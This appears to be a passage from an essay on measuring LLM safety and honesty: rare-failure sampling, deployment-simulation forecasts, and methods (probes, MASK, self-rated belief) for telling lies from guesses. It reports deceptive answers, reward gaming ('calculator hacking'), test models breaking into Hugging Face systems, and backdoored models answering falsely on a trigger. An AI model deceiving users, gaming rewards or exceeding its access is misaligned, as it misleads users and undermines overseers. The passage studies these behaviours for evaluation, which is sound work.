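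A forecast of the failure rate doesn't show what the failures will look like. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected rare behaviours by drawing 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They searched the responses for simple features such as a profane word or a Chinese character. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears about 500 times per prompt, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 5%.

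They used this collection to test methods meant to generate examples more efficiently. None was both efficient and faithful to the original model's behaviour. Prompting methods were efficient, but their examples differed greatly from the model's own rare responses. An evaluator who relied on these examples could spend time on failures that users will hardly ever see and overlook more likely ones.

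### The case for one response per conversation

The best argument for single-sample scores is that they estimate how many failures users will encounter. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the average failure probability. Sampling one response to each of many randomly chosen requests gives an unbiased estimate of that average if the requests and decoding settings match those in use. As with average Brier scores, a fixed number of responses gives a more precise estimate when spread over more requests.

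Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on each of 100 prompts, while another always fails on one prompt and never on the other 99. With one response per prompt, both have an expected failure rate of 1%, which is also how often users who each send one random prompt will see a failure. But this rate doesn't show what a user could get by trying repeatedly. With 100 attempts at every prompt, the first model fails at least once on about 63 prompts, and the second still fails on only one.

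Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. They used the share of responses showing each kind to forecast how often the released model would show it.

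Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which was hard to improve on because many rates had barely changed.

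The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 shows why test conditions must match actual use. The forecast for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

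This method can also miss very rare misbehaviour. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003%. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 responses without a failure, because the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses.

Defenders of single-sample scores can also argue that a proper scoring rule measures the wrong thing for safety. A single harmful act can be a safety failure, as when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For such harms, the relevant measure is the probability of a bad response rather than how well the model's probabilities match the truth.

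Suppose a model gives the correct maximum dose of a drug 60% of the time, a needlessly low dose 35% of the time and a dangerously high dose 5% of the time. A second model gives the correct dose 70% of the time and each of the wrong doses 15% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.715 and 0.865 (here, higher is better). The second model is better on both accuracy and the Brier score, but it is three times as likely to recommend the dangerous dose.

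This objection correctly rules out the Brier score as a safety measure. But the probability of a dangerous dose is also a property of the answer distribution, and evaluators can't measure it from one response. Evaluators who care about rare harms need less detail about the distribution than a Brier score uses, but they may need many more samples.

### Is a false answer a guess or a lie?

A count of false answers doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that knows them and misstates them. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word "lying" for cases where a model knows the true answer and has an incentive or instruction to give a false one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. It notes that it is generally difficult to establish what a model believes. Sometimes the conversation provides evidence, as when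 a tool has just returned the correct result.

One possible source of evidence is inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. Probes are sometimes right when the model's own answer is wrong, which has led some researchers to conclude that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions with two possible answers each. They looked at how confident the model and the probe were, and separated three causes of disagreement:

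- Confabulation: the model is confident in a wrong answer, while the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confident in a wrong answer, while the probe is confident in the right one.
- Heterogeneity: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Most disagreements occurred when the model or the probe was uncertain. Only one of the three question sets, CREAK, produced a significant number of cases that fit the pattern of deception, and the probe also made many errors on that set. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, and the probe's were right 71.0% of the time. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, and combining the two raised accuracy to 90.5%. The model's output therefore contained correct information that the probe lacked, which is hard to explain if the probe simply reveals what the model "really" knows.

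Even a confident mismatch doesn't prove deception, which is why Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks. Their results come from old models, linear probes and one style of prompt, so the proportions may differ today. The distinction between uncertain and confident disagreement still applies, and a single sampled answer isn't enough to tell them apart.

Repeated answers can also be used to test honesty, since a model with a settled belief should give the same answer whenever it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*, which has 1,500 examples. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client. They then ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the fact has only two possible values. If the neutral answers are consistent and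 contradict the statement made under pressure, the statement counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model is judged to have "no belief", and the false statement doesn't count as a lie.

This check should remove most pure guesses. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question gives the same answer all five times in about 6% of cases. If its statement under pressure is also random, the test will misclassify about 3% of its guesses as lies. A model whose guesses favour one answer will pass the check more often.

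The benchmark shows why accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. The rates of lying published for ten models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

A model whose answers are inconsistent can still be deceitful in a broader sense. Under pressure, it might invent a sales figure, probably a different one each time. MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie, but the model has still presented a made-up number as fact. To detect this, an evaluator has to check whether the model admits it doesn't know the figure when asked neutrally. Conversely, a model that repeats a misconception with and without pressure is consistent and wrong but hasn't lied.

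In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly by asking three open models to rate how likely each of their own answers was to be true. The models separately rated how firmly they could defend each answer. They often rated deceptive answers low for truth but higher for defensibility. Low belief distinguished deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when they didn't.

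This method tests stated belief rather than variation between samples, and it doesn't fully separate lies from guesses. A well-calibrated model that guesses a stranger's birthday should also rate its answer as probably wrong. The method can also miss false answers that training has built in. Other researchers had trained models to answer falsely when a hidden trigger appeared, and some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true.

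Combining the approaches would give better evidence than any of them alone. An evaluator could sample the answer repeatedly with and without pressure, and ask for the model's confidence each time. A change from one stable answer to another would suggest a lie, while wide variation under both conditions would suggest a guess. MASK comes close to this design, but it validated the judge's labels and did not test how well inconsistency separates guesses from lies.

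### What system cards report

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. *OpenAI's Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has separate sections for hallucinations and deception, so it at least doesn't treat every false answer as the same kind of failure.

In the card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance against the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. A similar curve over the number of attempts would show how quickly the chance of a failure grows. OpenAI also warns that figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards, so small differences between cards are weak evidence that a model has changed.

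A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". If a model gives one response to each of 500 randomly chosen prompts and never fails, its average failure rate is at most about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If it gives 500 responses to one prompt and never fails, the same limit applies to that prompt alone. Neither limit covers temperatures, tools or user behavior that differ from those in the test.

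Margins of error matter for factual tests too. Kalai and colleagues take a SimpleQA table from the GPT-5 system card that gives whole percentages without margins. The gap in error rates between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is too large to be chance, but their accuracy differs by only two points. If each model answered 1,000 questions once and the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, leaving little reason to think that either model was more accurate.
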